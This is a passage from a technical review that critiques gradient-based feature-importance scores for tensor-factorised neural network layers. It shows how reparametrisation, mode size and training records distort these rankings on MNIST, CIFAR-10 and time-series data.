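In this simple case, the score picks out the axis along which the images vary, which fits the phrase about modes being rich in structure. But images can vary a lot along an axis that is no use for the prediction. The synthetic datasets cannot separate variation from usefulness, because if only the rows vary, any label that depends on the image must depend on the rows. A better test would use images with both black rows and black columns, and labels that depend on only one of the two.

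### Digits and clothes

Calvi and colleagues next ran experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. The MNIST network had one hidden layer of 300 ReLUs, and the Fashion-MNIST network had two hidden layers, of 300 and 200 units. In each network, they replaced the 300-unit layer with a Tucker layer, using the two core sizes from the first section.

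The two versions of the paper give different accuracies:

| Dataset | Compression | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 98.1% | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 18.73-fold | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| MNIST | 66.63-fold | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18.73-fold | 81.1% | 85.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.63-fold | 79.75% | 82.3% |

In the revised version, the MNIST network trained on 60,000 images instead of 50,000, but its uncompressed accuracy was lower. In both versions, the strongest compression lowers accuracy by at most four percentage points. This is decent evidence that a Tucker layer can replace a full layer on these datasets, but it is not evidence about feature importance, because a layer can compress well whether or not its gradients are meaningful.

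On MNIST, the row and column scores were about the same for both core sizes. Calvi and colleagues find this plausible, since white digits on a black background look similarly complex in both directions. It probably is plausible, but nobody knows the true relative importance of rows and columns here, and we would expect random factors to produce the same tie as equally important axes.

On Fashion-MNIST, they argue that the second mode, the horizontal position in the image, should matter more because a coat and a dress take up about the same vertical space but differ horizontally. They then say that the gradients reflect this, but the inequality they print is the opposite, with $S_1$ larger than $S_2$ on average.

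Both versions of the paper have the same inequality. According to the figure caption in both, the second mode seems to carry more structural information, which agrees with the argument, so the inequality is probably a misprint. If it isn't, the larger gradient belongs to the mode the paper treats as less important, which contradicts the paper's interpretation of the synthetic data.

Even if we accept the verbal argument, the expected answer comes from comparing two items of clothing by eye, and a different pair suggests a different answer. For instance, a sneaker is low and wide, so its height helps to distinguish it from a coat. A simple way to get an expected answer without guessing is to average each image across its width, leaving only the vertical variation, and train a classifier on the result. We can then do the same across the height and compare the accuracies.

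### Why colour ranks first

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, so each image has a third tensor mode, made up of the red, green and blue channels. Calvi and colleagues again replaced a first hidden layer of 300 units, this time with a core of 10 by 10 by 3 by 10. Accuracy fell from 53.8% to 48.03%, with a reported compression factor of 152.45. (For this figure they count the full-size factor matrices in the uncompressed layer. Counted as they did for MNIST, the factor would be 138.6.)

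The colour mode got the highest score of the three. Calvi and colleagues conclude that colour plays a major role in classifying these images.

The problem with this conclusion is the score's denominator. The Frobenius norm of a matrix with $N$ entries of size $a$ is $a\sqrt{N}$, so dividing by $N$ leaves $a/\sqrt{N}$, which is larger for smaller matrices. The row factor has $32 \times 10 = 320$ entries and the colour factor has $3 \times 3 = 9$. If every entry of every gradient had the same size, the colour factor would score $\sqrt{320/9} \approx 6$ times as high as the row factor.

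Pure noise is another reasonable baseline besides equal entries. Suppose that the entries of the full weight gradient $D$ are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, and that the columns of each factor are orthogonal unit vectors. The norm of each factor's gradient is then typically proportional to $\sqrt{I_n}$. After division by $I_n R_n$, the score for colour is about 11 times the score for the rows.

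| Mode | Factor size | Entries | Score with equal entries (rows = 1) | Score with a random weight gradient (rows = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 32 × 10 | 320 | 1 | 1 |
| Columns | 32 × 10 | 320 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 3 × 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 10.9 |

So colour would come first even if the network learned nothing from it. The ranking would be informative only if the gap were much larger than these baselines, and Calvi and colleagues do not state its size in their text. Dividing by $\sqrt{I_n R_n}$ instead would give the root-mean-square entry and remove the sixfold bias, but colour would still score 1.8 times as high as the rows under the random baseline.

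The problem arises only when the modes differ in size, which in this paper happens only for CIFAR-10. The comparisons on the greyscale datasets are unaffected because their row and column factors have the same number of entries.

This does not show that colour is unimportant on CIFAR-10, and Calvi and colleagues have separate evidence that it helps. A direct test would be to turn the test images grey, or shuffle their colour channels, and measure how much accuracy the same network loses.

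### Adding colour information to VGG-16

Separate evidence comes from VGG-16, a convolutional network for images. Calvi and colleagues removed its last two convolutional layers, which made training about 12% faster but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.3% to 86.2%. They then tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by giving the reduced network a summary of one tensor mode.

For colour, the summary is a 3 by 3 table with an entry for each pair of channels. The entry for red and green, for example, is the product of the red and green values at each pixel, summed over the whole image. Six of the table's nine numbers are distinct. A separate layer of 512 units takes these numbers as input, and the network adds this layer's outputs to those of its own first fully connected layer. The summaries for rows and columns are 32 by 32 tables computed the same way.

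| Network | Accuracy | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full VGG-16 | 91.3% | none |
| Reduced VGG-16 | 86.2% | about 12% |
| Reduced, with row summary | 86.4% | about 10% |
| Reduced, with column summary | 86.9% | about 10% |
| Reduced, with colour summary | 89.2% | about 10% |

The colour summary recovered 3.0 of the 5.1 lost points, while the other two recovered 0.2 and 0.7. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of around 86% has a standard error of about 0.35 points. The two smaller gains could easily be due to chance, but the colour gain is too large for that. However, we can't tell from one accuracy per network how much the results vary between training runs.

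The row and column summaries are also good controls because they use the same 512 extra units and supply far more numbers. The gain from colour therefore isn't just due to a bigger network.

This experiment is the paper's best evidence about colour, and it does not depend on the gradient score. Comparing the three summaries without a Tucker layer would have given the same result. The experiment and the score both rank colour first, but this agreement is only weak evidence for the score, which ranks a three-channel mode first almost automatically.

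The experiment's result about colour is also fairly specific. The nine numbers are calculated from the full colour image, which the reduced network already receives, so they contain no new information. In the terms of the first section, their conditional statistical importance is zero. They must help because the reduced network does not compute them well itself. A convolutional network is already good at finding spatial patterns, which may be why the row and column summaries added so little. A fully connected network has different weaknesses, so we cannot infer from this result how much the network with the Tucker layer relied on colour.

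Calvi's doctoral thesis, *Higher order tensor decompositions for machine intelligence* (2020), repeats the claim that the method gives insight into training, and cites CIFAR-10 as evidence of the method's practical benefits. The VGG-16 accuracies show a practical benefit of adding colour summaries. The score helped identify colour as a mode to try, but with only three modes, trying all of them is not much work.

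### Significance in decomposed convolution kernels

Wang, Guo and Yue (2021), in *Tensor decomposition to Compress Convolutional Layers in Deep Learning*, make a similar claim about CP decompositions, using the size of the factors instead of their gradients. They criticise the Tucker layer of Calvi and colleagues because a Tucker decomposition is not unique. They argue that its factors may be an arbitrary rotation of the true underlying components, which makes them hard to interpret. A CP decomposition is unique under mild conditions, and they see this as a reason to trust its components.

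A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a grid of outputs called a feature map. The weights of all the filters form a tensor called the kernel, whose modes are the height and width of the filters, the input channels and the output channels. Wang and colleagues write the kernel as

$$k_{ijsn} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{sr}\, d_{nr},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are positions within a filter, $s$ is the input channel and $n$ is the output channel. They train the four sets of vectors directly. Convolution is linear, so each of the $R$ terms, or "kernel groups", produces its own set of feature maps, and the layer's output before the activation function is their sum.

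They tested the layer on MNIST and on photographs of magnetic tiles, where the task was to recognise five kinds of defect or none. The tile dataset had 563 training images and 100 test images. With one convolutional layer of eight 3 by 3 filters, the results were:

| Layer | Weights in the layer | MNIST accuracy | Tile accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 72 | 97.94% | 93% |
| One kernel group | 15 | 95.18% | 94% |
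| Five kernel groups | 75 | 97.82% | 95% |

To interpret the layer, Wang and colleagues used the version with five groups, which has slightly more weights than the ordinary layer and so does not compress it. They plotted each group's feature maps beside the overall feature maps. The maps from the group with the largest $c_r$ had almost the same pattern as the overall ones. They concluded that the size of $c_r$ indicates how significant a group's features are, and suggested keeping only the most significant group to save computation.

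They judged the similarity by eye and did not remove any groups to test the effect. Using $c_r$ alone is also a problem because its value depends on how the group is scaled. Both datasets have a single input channel, so $c_r$ is one number that multiplies everything else in the group. Doubling it and halving $d_r$ leaves the group's feature maps the same, and CP decompositions are unique only up to this kind of rescaling. For example, a group with $c_r = 2$ whose other three vectors have lengths 0.5, 0.5 and 1 has an overall size of 0.5, while a group with $c_r = 1$ and three vectors of length 1 has an overall size of 1. To compare the groups, one would at least need to multiply the lengths of all four vectors.

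Even the overall size of a group's weights is not the size of its effect, because the effect depends on the inputs as well. *Distribution-Aware Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) deals with the same issue in compression. The usual way to compress a layer is to find factors whose product $\widetilde W$ is as close as possible to the original weights $W$. This paper instead fits Tucker and CP factors by minimising

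$$\left\lVert (W - \widetilde W)\,\Sigma^{1/2} \right\rVert_F,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. This measures the change in the layer's output, not the change in its weights. An error in the weights of a pixel that never varies costs nothing, while an error in the weights of a pixel that varies a lot is expensive. The same quantity could rank the kernel groups of Wang and colleagues: leave out one group, call the result $\widetilde W$, and see how large the change in the output is.

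That would still not show which group the classifier relies on. A group could dominate the feature maps with a pattern that is similar for every digit, while a smaller group separates a 4 from a 9. A network retrained with a single group can be nearly as accurate, at least on these easy tasks. But the retrained group need not resemble any of the five in the larger network, so this result, like the retraining test in the first section, is weak evidence about the original network.

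### Reading the values between the factors

Hamreras and colleagues make a broader case for factorised networks in a position paper that has no experiments of its own. They focus on the bond indices, the indices that neighbouring factors share and that disappear when the factors are multiplied. In the Tucker formula these are $p$, $q$ and $s$. A factorised layer is equivalent to a stack of simpler layers, and the bond indices label the values that pass between them, which an ordinary layer does not have. In the layer with a core of 10 by 10 by 30, these values are 100 numbers and then 30.

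Hamreras and colleagues suggest that these intermediate values could help researchers follow how features develop from layer to layer. This idea is easier to test than a score based on gradient sizes. The 30 numbers have definite values for each image, so a researcher can set one to zero, or replace it with its value from another image, and observe how the network's output changes. Any change would be direct evidence about what the network computes.

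Another approach starts from the function instead of the weights. In the talk *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability*, Pareja Monturiol (2025) presented an algorithm that represents a whole trained model as a tensor train, a chain of small tensors. The algorithm needs only a set of sample points and the ability to query the model, so the weights and the course of training affect the result only through the model's outputs. This avoids the main objection to the Tucker gradient score. However, Calvi and colleagues make a different claim, so the algorithm's success would not support their score.

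However, the intermediate values in a factorised layer are not unique. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between two factors, as in the first section, replaces the 30 numbers with 30 mixtures of them without changing the network's outputs. Setting the seventh number to zero is a well-defined experiment, but its result depends on which of these equivalent sets of factors training happened to produce.

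## Why the same layer can have different factors

Reparametrising a layer leaves the network's output the same but can change the weight gradients of the layer's factors. Measuring importance from those gradients therefore requires knowing how much of their size comes from the layer itself and how much from the choice of factorisation.

### Three ways to rewrite a layer

If we divide the incoming weights and offset of a ReLU unit by ten, its output becomes ten times smaller. If we also multiply its outgoing weights by ten, the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) proves that if we use any positive factor $\rho$ in place of ten, the gradient for the incoming weights becomes $\rho$ times larger, the gradient for the outgoing weights becomes $\rho$ times smaller, and gradients in the rest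 of the network stay the same. The result holds for any depth, provided the network has no normalisation layers. The gradient for the incoming weights grows because adding 0.001 to a weight that is now ten times smaller is a tenfold larger relative change.

A product of two factors has more freedom. Let $W = UV$, where $V$ maps the input to $r$ numbers and $U$ maps those to the outputs. For any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $A$,

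$$(UA)(A^{-1}V) = UV.$$

If $D$ is the weight gradient of the whole layer, the gradient for $U$ is $DV^\top$. After the change it is

$$D\,(A^{-1}V)^\top = (DV^\top)\,A^{-\top},$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $A$. So whatever $A$ does to the factor, the gradient undergoes roughly the opposite.

In a Tucker layer, we can multiply a factor by an invertible matrix and cancel the change by multiplying the core by the inverse along the same mode (*An optimization approach for dynamical Tucker tensor approximation*, 2017). In the notation of the previous section, the layer unfolded along mode $n$ is $W_{(n)} = U^{(n)} B_n^\top$, where $B_n$ combines the core and the other factors. Replacing $U^{(n)}$ with $U^{(n)}A$ turns $B_n$ into $B_n A^{-\top}$, so the factor's gradient, $D_{(n)}B_n$, is again multiplied by $A^{-\top}$. The gradients for the other factors don't change.

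*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the reparametrisations that different components allow. Two linear layers in a row allow any invertible matrix between them. ReLUs between the layers allow positive rescaling, and tanh units allow only changes of sign, though we can reorder the units in either case. Factorising a layer therefore makes its parameters more ambiguous, because there is no activation function between the factors. The Tucker layer with a core of 10 by 10 by 30 has 12,560 parameters, and the three matrices we can insert have $10^2 + 10^2 + 30^2 = 1{,}100$ free entries, whereas an ordinary layer of 300 ReLUs has 300 free scales for its 235,200 weights.

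### A factor of 100

Suppose a layer has one output and weights $w_{ij} = g\,u_i v_j$, with $g = 1$. The input is a 2 by 2 image with a white left column (ones) and a black right column (zeros), and the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 1. We then divide $u$ by 10 and multiply $v$ by 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Row factor $u$ | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Column factor $v$ | (1, 1) | (10, 10) |
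| Every weight $w_{ij}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for $u$ | (1, 1) | (10, 10) |
| Its size | 1.41 | 14.1 |
| Gradient for $v$ | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Its size | 2 | 0.2 |
| Row size divided by column size | 0.71 | 71 |

The layer computes the same function in both columns of the table, but the ratio of the gradient sizes changes by a factor of 100. After the change, the gradient score of Calvi and colleagues would rank the image's rows first instead of its columns.

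The ranking is even easier to change when the factorisation has a core to absorb the scales. If we multiply one factor by $a$ and divide the core by $a$, that factor's gradient is divided by $a$ and the other factors' gradients stay the same. We can therefore set the size of each mode's gradient separately to any positive value, as long as it isn't already zero, and get any ranking we like. Colour ranked first on CIFAR-10. If we multiplied that network's colour factor by 1,000 and divided its core by 1,000, every prediction would be the same, but the colour score at those weights would be 1,000 times smaller.

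Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves a similar theorem for the attention heads of language models. An attention head has a query matrix and a key matrix, and only their product affects the output, so one can be scaled up and the other scaled down to compensate. Kim rescaled these pairs in trained classifiers, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads by the size of their gradients before and after. In 66 such tests, the two top-three lists typically shared only one head.

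Kim also used the rankings to decide which heads to remove. In the largest of 14 tests, on a model that labels sentences as positive or negative, the two rankings agreed on 18 of the 22 heads. After the removals, one network was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing.

### Does anyone rescale factors in practice?

A natural defence of gradient scores is that these rescalings are artificial. Nobody divides a factor by ten during training, so we should judge the scores by the factors that training produces.

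Kim measured how unequal the query and key matrices were in eight public models and found that scales between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance them. The ratio of the two gradients changes by the square of the scale, so balancing would change it by at most about 30%, far less than a factor of 100. Even so, Kim reports that some rankings changed under the mildest rescalings tested. Larger changes occur in practice because some compression software deliberately rescales neighbouring layers to make the weights easier to store.

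When factors are trained from scratch, their scales come from the random starting values. Common initialisation rules give smaller entries to wider layers, so a 32 by 10 factor and a 3 by 3 factor would usually start at different scales. Training doesn't necessarily remove this difference. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a result that very small gradient steps preserve a measure of the imbalance between neighbouring factors in a plain product of matrices.

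The scales also affect further training. *Path-SGD* (2015) notes that ordinary gradient descent treats equivalent networks differently, because shrinking a weight enlarges its gradient. In the table above, one small training step changes the weights $w_{ij}$ through $u$ 100 times as much after the rescaling as before, and through $v$ one hundredth as much. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) finds the same problem with most optimisers used for LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a large model by training a product of two small matrices.

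Wang gives an example of two networks that start with the same function and learn the same function, but divide it differently among their units. Each has eight ReLU units that start with the same incoming direction and contribute equally to the output, and both networks are trained on a target made of a single ReLU. In the first network, all eight units have the same balance of incoming and outgoing weights, and each learns an equal share of the target. In the second, one unit has larger outgoing weights relative to its incoming ones, and the other seven have the reverse. That one unit learns the whole target, and the contributions of the others shrink to zero.

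A large factor gradient reflects importance in training in one sense, because the factor is driving the changes in the weights. But how much it drives them depends partly on the scales at which the factors started, so a large gradient doesn't show that the corresponding axis of the image matters more, even for training.

### What weight times gradient preserves

Multiplying each entry of a factor by its gradient removes some of the arbitrariness, because rescaling the factors to make an entry larger also makes its gradient smaller. The results below follow from the definitions in a few steps.

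For row $i$ of the factor for mode $n$, add up the products:

$$r_i = \sum_p U^{(n)}_{ip}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial U^{(n)}_{ip}} = \left(D_{(n)} B_n U^{(n)\top}\right)_{ii} = \left(D_{(n)} W_{(n)}^\top\right)_{ii}.$$

The last expression contains only the weights and their gradients, not the factors, so $r_i$ cannot depend on $A$. $r_i$ is the sum of each weight times its gradient over all the weights attached to index $i$, such as those from one image row.

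Adding up the rows gives

$$\sum_i r_i = \sum_{\text{all weights}} \text{weight} \times \text{weight gradient}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the mode, so the total is the same for every mode and can't rank them. The row sums can still rank the indices within a mode. In the example, the two image rows score 1 and 1, and the two image columns score 2 and 0, with the 0 for the black column. Each pair adds up to 2, and the rescaling doesn't change any of the scores.

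*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) gives related results for whole networks. In a ReLU network, the sum of weight times gradient over the weights entering a hidden unit equals the sum over the weights leaving it. If we leave out offsets, the total is also the same for every layer. For two factors, Kim uses a stronger identity, in which multiplying each factor by its gradient gives the same $r$ by $r$ matrix. The diagonal of this matrix sums to the total for each factor.

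Tanaka and colleagues show that when layers have equal total scores, larger layers have a lower average score per weight because the total is divided among more weights. Pruning methods that remove the lowest-scoring weights can then delete the largest layer entirely, which makes the network untrainable. Averages are also misleading within a Tucker layer. A colour factor with 9 entries would have an average score about 36 times that of a row factor with 320 entries and the same total, regardless of the images.

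The row sums have a familiar meaning in the first layer of a network. The weight gradient there is $\delta_k x_{ij}$, so summing over the units gives

$$r_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

for one image. This is each pixel's value times the sensitivity of the loss to that pixel, added across the image row. Anyone could compute it for each pixel of an ordinary network without using a factorisation.

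The row sum is an improvement because it depends only on the network's function and the data, but it has weaknesses as an importance score. Positive and negative terms can cancel. When training reaches a point where the total gradient is zero, every row sum over the training set is also zero, so we would have to take absolute values image by image or record the sums earlier. A black pixel always scores zero, because its value is zero. If we swap black and white in all the images and adjust the first layer to match, the network makes the same predictions, but now the formerly white pixels score zero. The scores therefore depend on which shade we call zero, and that choice is as arbitrary as the scale of a factor.

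The products for a single *column* of a factor are less robust. Rescaling doesn't change them, but mixing the columns with a matrix $A$ does, so we can't use them to determine which of the 10 row profiles in a Tucker factor is most important.

### Orthonormal factors

The usual solution is to require that the columns of each factor be orthogonal unit vectors. We can put any Tucker layer in this form by moving the rest of each factor into the core. After that, the only matrices we can insert are rotations and reflections, which don't change the size of a gradient, so the factor of 100 disappears.

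It also gives the mode score a definite meaning. When the columns of $U^{(n)}$ are orthonormal,

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial U^{(n)}}\right\rVert_F = \left\lVert D_{(n)} B_n U^{(n)\top}\right\rVert_F = \left\lVert D_{(n)} W_{(n)}^\top\right\rVert_F.$$

This is the size of the matrix whose diagonal contains the row sums $r_i$. Unlike the total of the diagonal, this size can differ between modes, so it can be used to rank them.

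With orthonormal factors, the score in the 2 by 2 example is 2 for the rows and 2.83 for the columns, however we scale $u$ and $v$ at the start. The layer adds up the four pixels, so it treats rows and columns identically. The columns score higher only because this image varies from left to right. Orthonormal factors also don't remove the bias towards small modes, since the random baseline that scored colour about 11 times higher than the rows already used them.

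Rotations still make the individual columns arbitrary. Kim considers deleting one of the $r$ numbers that pass between two factors. Depending on which equivalent factors we start from, the resulting change in $W$ can be as small as its smallest nonzero singular value or as large as we like. If the columns of $U$ are orthonormal, the change can't exceed the largest singular value. That is a much smaller range, but the effect of setting, say, the seventh number to zero still depends on which equivalent factors we use.

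### Training that follows the geometry

Orthonormal factors fix the measurement at one moment, but the course of training may still depend on the factors. Zangrando and co-authors remove this dependence too. They treat the tensors with given Tucker ranks as a curved surface inside the space of all weight tensors, and move $W$ along the surface in the direction closest to the one that ordinary training would take:

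$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -P(W)\,\nabla_W L.$$

Here $P(W)$ projects the gradient onto the directions that stay on the surface. The factors don't appear in the equation, so the path of $W$ doesn't depend on how we factor it.

The practical algorithm computes the gradient for every factor, adds the columns of each gradient to the columns of its factor, and makes the combined set orthonormal. It then rewrites the core in this larger set of directions and takes a training step on the core alone. Finally, it compresses the core and drops the weakest directions, which also sets the new ranks. The larger set of directions depends on the gradient only through the space its columns span. Multiplying the gradient by $A^{-\top}$ doesn't change that space, so the algorithm discards exactly the part of the gradient that depends on the choice of factors.

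On CIFAR-10, this method removed 94.4% of the convolutional weights of VGG-16 and reached 90.23% accuracy, against 92.01% for the full network. Training the Tucker factors directly removed 91.4% of the weights and reached 86.71%. The method was also faster and more reliable on a small network that started with badly scaled factors. These results are good reasons to train this way, but they aren't evidence about feature importance, which Zangrando doesn't try to measure.

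The obvious mode score to build from this method would be how fast each factor turns. In the exact equations, the change in $U^{(n)}$ is multiplied by $I - U^{(n)}U^{(n)\top}$, which keeps only the directions the factor doesn't already cover. The 3 by 3 colour factor from the CIFAR-10 experiment covers all three colour directions, so this matrix is zero and the factor never moves. Colour would come last on every dataset, whereas the published score puts it first almost automatically, so neither ranking would give us any information about colour.

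### Kruskal's condition

The CP decomposition has no core, and its columns usually can't mix. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal gave a condition under which a CP decomposition is unique apart from the order of its terms and the scaling of the vectors within each term. Let $k_n$ be the largest number such that *every* choice of $k_n$ columns from factor $n$ is linearly independent. For $d$ modes and $R$ terms, Jacobsson (2025), in *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors*, states the condition as

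$$k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_d \ge 2R + d - 1.$$

According to *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020), a matrix factorisation can be unique only if the matrix has rank 1 or we add a strong requirement such as orthogonality.

The CP layer from the first section, with factors of 28 by 30, 28 by 30 and 300 by 30, can easily meet the condition, because the sum on the left can reach $28 + 28 + 30 = 86$ and must be at least 62.

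Wang, Guo and Yue relied on this uniqueness when they interpreted a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters, one input channel and eight output channels, which they decomposed into five terms. For that layer, the sum in Kruskal's condition is at most $3 + 3 + 1 + 5 = 12$, and the condition requires at least 13. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that their decomposition is unique, although it may still be, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

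When the condition holds, each term is a definite part of $W$, which orthonormality alone does not guarantee. We can then take one vector of a term, multiply each entry by its gradient, and add up the products. *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (2021) gives a formula for the gradient with respect to such a vector, which implies that the sum is the same for every vector in the term. We can therefore use the sum to rank terms, but not modes.

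Even when a decomposition is unique, its factors can still be rescaled. The layer $w_{ij} = g\,u_i v_j$ has rank 1, so its decomposition is already as unique as it can be, and the factor of 100 comes entirely from rescaling.

### Scores from the whole weight tensor

One could also ignore the factors and use the weight gradient $D$ of the whole layer, for example by scoring each pixel by the size of $D$ over all the weights attached to it. This score is the same however the layer is factorised, but it still depends on how weights are scaled between layers. If we shrink a ReLU unit's incoming weights a hundredfold and enlarge its outgoing weights to compensate, that unit's part of $D$ becomes a hundred times larger and can dominate the ranking of the pixels.

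On a single image, scoring pixels by the size of their weight gradients ranks them by brightness, whatever the network has learned. The gradient for a pixel's weight to unit $k$ is $\delta_k$ times the pixel's value, so the gradient's size across all units is the pixel's brightness times a number that is the same for every pixel.

Kim proposes another score for a pair of factors, which combines the factors with their gradients and stays the same whichever invertible matrix is inserted. It gives one number for the pair, so it can compare different pairs but not the two factors within a pair. Kim also removed each attention head and measured the effect. The resulting decisions were the same for every rescaled version of a model, as they had to be, because a head's contribution to the output doesn't depend on how the scale is divided between its query and key matrices.

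## Weight and gradient records kept during training

A factor's gradient depends on how we factorise the layer, but a very simple factor leaves few choices to make. Chan and Veas (2024, *Scientific Reports*) proposed multiplying each input feature by its own adjustable number before it enters the network. Every number starts at 1, so the extra layer has no effect at first. Each feature's importance score then comes from the history of its number during training. *Explainability and importance estimate of time series classifier via embedded neural network* (Chan, Šimić and Veas, 2025) extended the method to time series.

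Other methods record the first layer's weights, or the input gradients, throughout training. Such a record is useful because weight gradients can vanish once a network fits its data. But the features that influenced training may not be the ones the finished network uses.

### One scale per input

A scale $p_i$ multiplies each feature $x_i$, so the network receives $z_i = p_i x_i$. Chan and colleagues call this a pairwise layer and use it in two ways.

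A weight profile trains the scales along with the network's other parameters and uses the final size of $p_i$ as the score. Chan and colleagues call the unrestricted version Weight-Naive and treat it as a baseline. It is flawed because the scale of a pixel that is black in every image never changes, so that pixel keeps a score of 1 and ranks above a useful pixel whose scale fell to 0.9.

For a gradient profile, the scales stay fixed at 1, so the network trains exactly as it would without the layer. The software still calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each scale for every batch, the small group of examples processed in one training step.

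Chan and colleagues turn these gradients into three scores. Grad-AUC adds up a feature's gradients within each epoch, plots the totals against time, and takes the absolute value of the area under the curve. Grad-ROC does the same with the differences between successive epochs. Grad-STD replaces each epoch's total with the standard deviation across its batches.

### What the gradient record adds up to

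By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = x_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

and at $p_i = 1$ this is $x_i\,\partial L/\partial x_i$, the feature's value times the sensitivity of the loss to it. If the next layer is fully connected with weights $w_{ki}$, it also equals

$$\sum_k w_{ki}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ki}}.$$

This is the weight-times-gradient sum from the previous section, computed for one feature at a time, so the extra layer isn't strictly needed. Fixing the scales at 1 also prevents them from growing while the first layer's weights shrink, or the reverse.

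With plain gradient descent, the whole record reduces to something simple. Each step changes a weight by $-\eta$ times its gradient, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the steps are small, the squared length of the weights attached to feature $i$ changes by $-2\eta\,\partial L/\partial p_i$. Adding up the steps gives

$$\eta \sum_{\text{steps}} \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} \approx \tfrac12\left(\lVert w_i^{\text{start}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_i^{\text{end}}\rVert^2\right).$$

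Grad-AUC is the absolute value of the sum on the left, except that the area formula weights the first and last epochs differently. So under plain gradient descent, the score measures only how much the feature's weights grew or shrank.

Suppose a linear model has two independent inputs with variance 1, and the target is $0.5x_1 + 0.2x_2$. The weights start at −0.5 and 0.1, and training brings them to the correct values of 0.5 and 0.2. The squared weight on $x_1$ is 0.25 both before and after training, so its record adds up to zero. The squared weight on $x_2$ grows from 0.01 to 0.04, so its record adds up to 0.015 in size. Grad-AUC therefore ranks $x_2$ first, although the trained model depends 2.5 times as strongly on $x_1$. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a wide layer, where each feature has hundreds of weights with random starting signs, but the score still measures how much the squared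 weights grew during training rather than how strongly the trained model depends on each feature.

Grad-ROC discards most of the record. It adds up the differences between successive epochs, so the values from the middle epochs cancel. Only the first two and last two epochs affect the score if we use the formula as Chan and colleagues print it and calculate areas with the usual trapezoid rule. For one of their networks, which trained for 300 epochs, the other 296 would not affect the score.

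Values cannot cancel out in Grad-STD, because a standard deviation is never negative. However, Grad-STD measures how much a feature's gradient varies between batches, which depends partly on the batch size and on noise in the data.

### Why an ordinary layer gives no such record

If we replaced the scales with an ordinary dense layer $z = Mx$, the gradient for the entry $M_{ij}$ would be $x_j\,\partial L/\partial z_i$, so feature $j$ would have a column of gradients. Even if $M$ started as the identity matrix, training would soon make the off-diagonal entries nonzero, and each $z_i$ would become a mixture of features. The pairwise layer is the special case where $M$ stays diagonal.

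*Machine learning to predict microbial community functions* scores each feature by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that feature's first-layer weights, averaged over the hidden units. On any single example, these scores still rank the features by their values, the same fault as in the weight-gradient scores at the end of the previous section. The pairwise layer avoids this because its gradient multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight itself before adding the products.

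### Tests on time series

For a time series with several channels, such as temperature and humidity, Chan and colleagues use either one scale per channel or one per channel at each time step. They compared their scores with those from Deep Feature Selection and NeuralFS, two earlier methods that also put trainable weights in front of a network, and from DeepLIFT, which explains individual predictions of a trained network.

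The simulated datasets had three classes, 300 series per class and 1,000 time steps. The network was a single linear layer. Over five splits of the data, the gradient scores consistently identified the periods and channels that distinguished the classes. In one dataset, Weight-Naive gave high importance to a channel of pure noise. This may be because the networks were trained with Adam, which divides each gradient by its typical size before taking a step. A scale with tiny, noisy gradients can then move about as fast as one with large gradients. The gradient profile stores the gradients before this division.

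The simulation is an easy test for a score that multiplies by the input's value. Chan and colleagues generated the noise with a mean of 0 and a spread of only 0.02. If the noise channel was that faint, its score would have been low even with a large weight. Agreement with DeepLIFT adds little evidence, because for a single linear layer DeepLIFT multiplies each weight by the input's difference from a reference value. With a reference of zero, it also gives faint inputs low scores. A noise channel as strong as the signals would have made the test more informative.

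In a test on brain recordings from 19 people, the network had to detect when an augmented-reality display contradicted what the person expected. The gradient scores were highest between about 0.4 and 0.8 seconds after the display appeared, which roughly matches the times that earlier research identified. But the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.34 on the contradictory trials. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that scores from such a weak classifier are unlikely to represent the data fully.

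The next dataset records whether a room is occupied. To check the importance scores, the network was retrained without each signal in turn, then with each signal alone. With all five signals, the network's F1 score was 0.983.

| Signal | F1 without it | F1 with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.943 | 0.981 |
| CO₂ | 0.983 | 0.931 |
| Temperature | 0.983 | 0.713 |
| Humidity ratio | 0.983 | 0.553 |
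| Humidity | 0.983 | 0.441 |

With one scale per channel, all the methods except Deep Feature Selection ranked light first. Weight-Naive and NeuralFS also gave CO₂ a high score, but its gradient scores were not high. Chan and colleagues suggest that the network came to rely too heavily on light. This is plausible, because once the network can predict most of the labels from light, little error remains to produce a gradient for CO₂.

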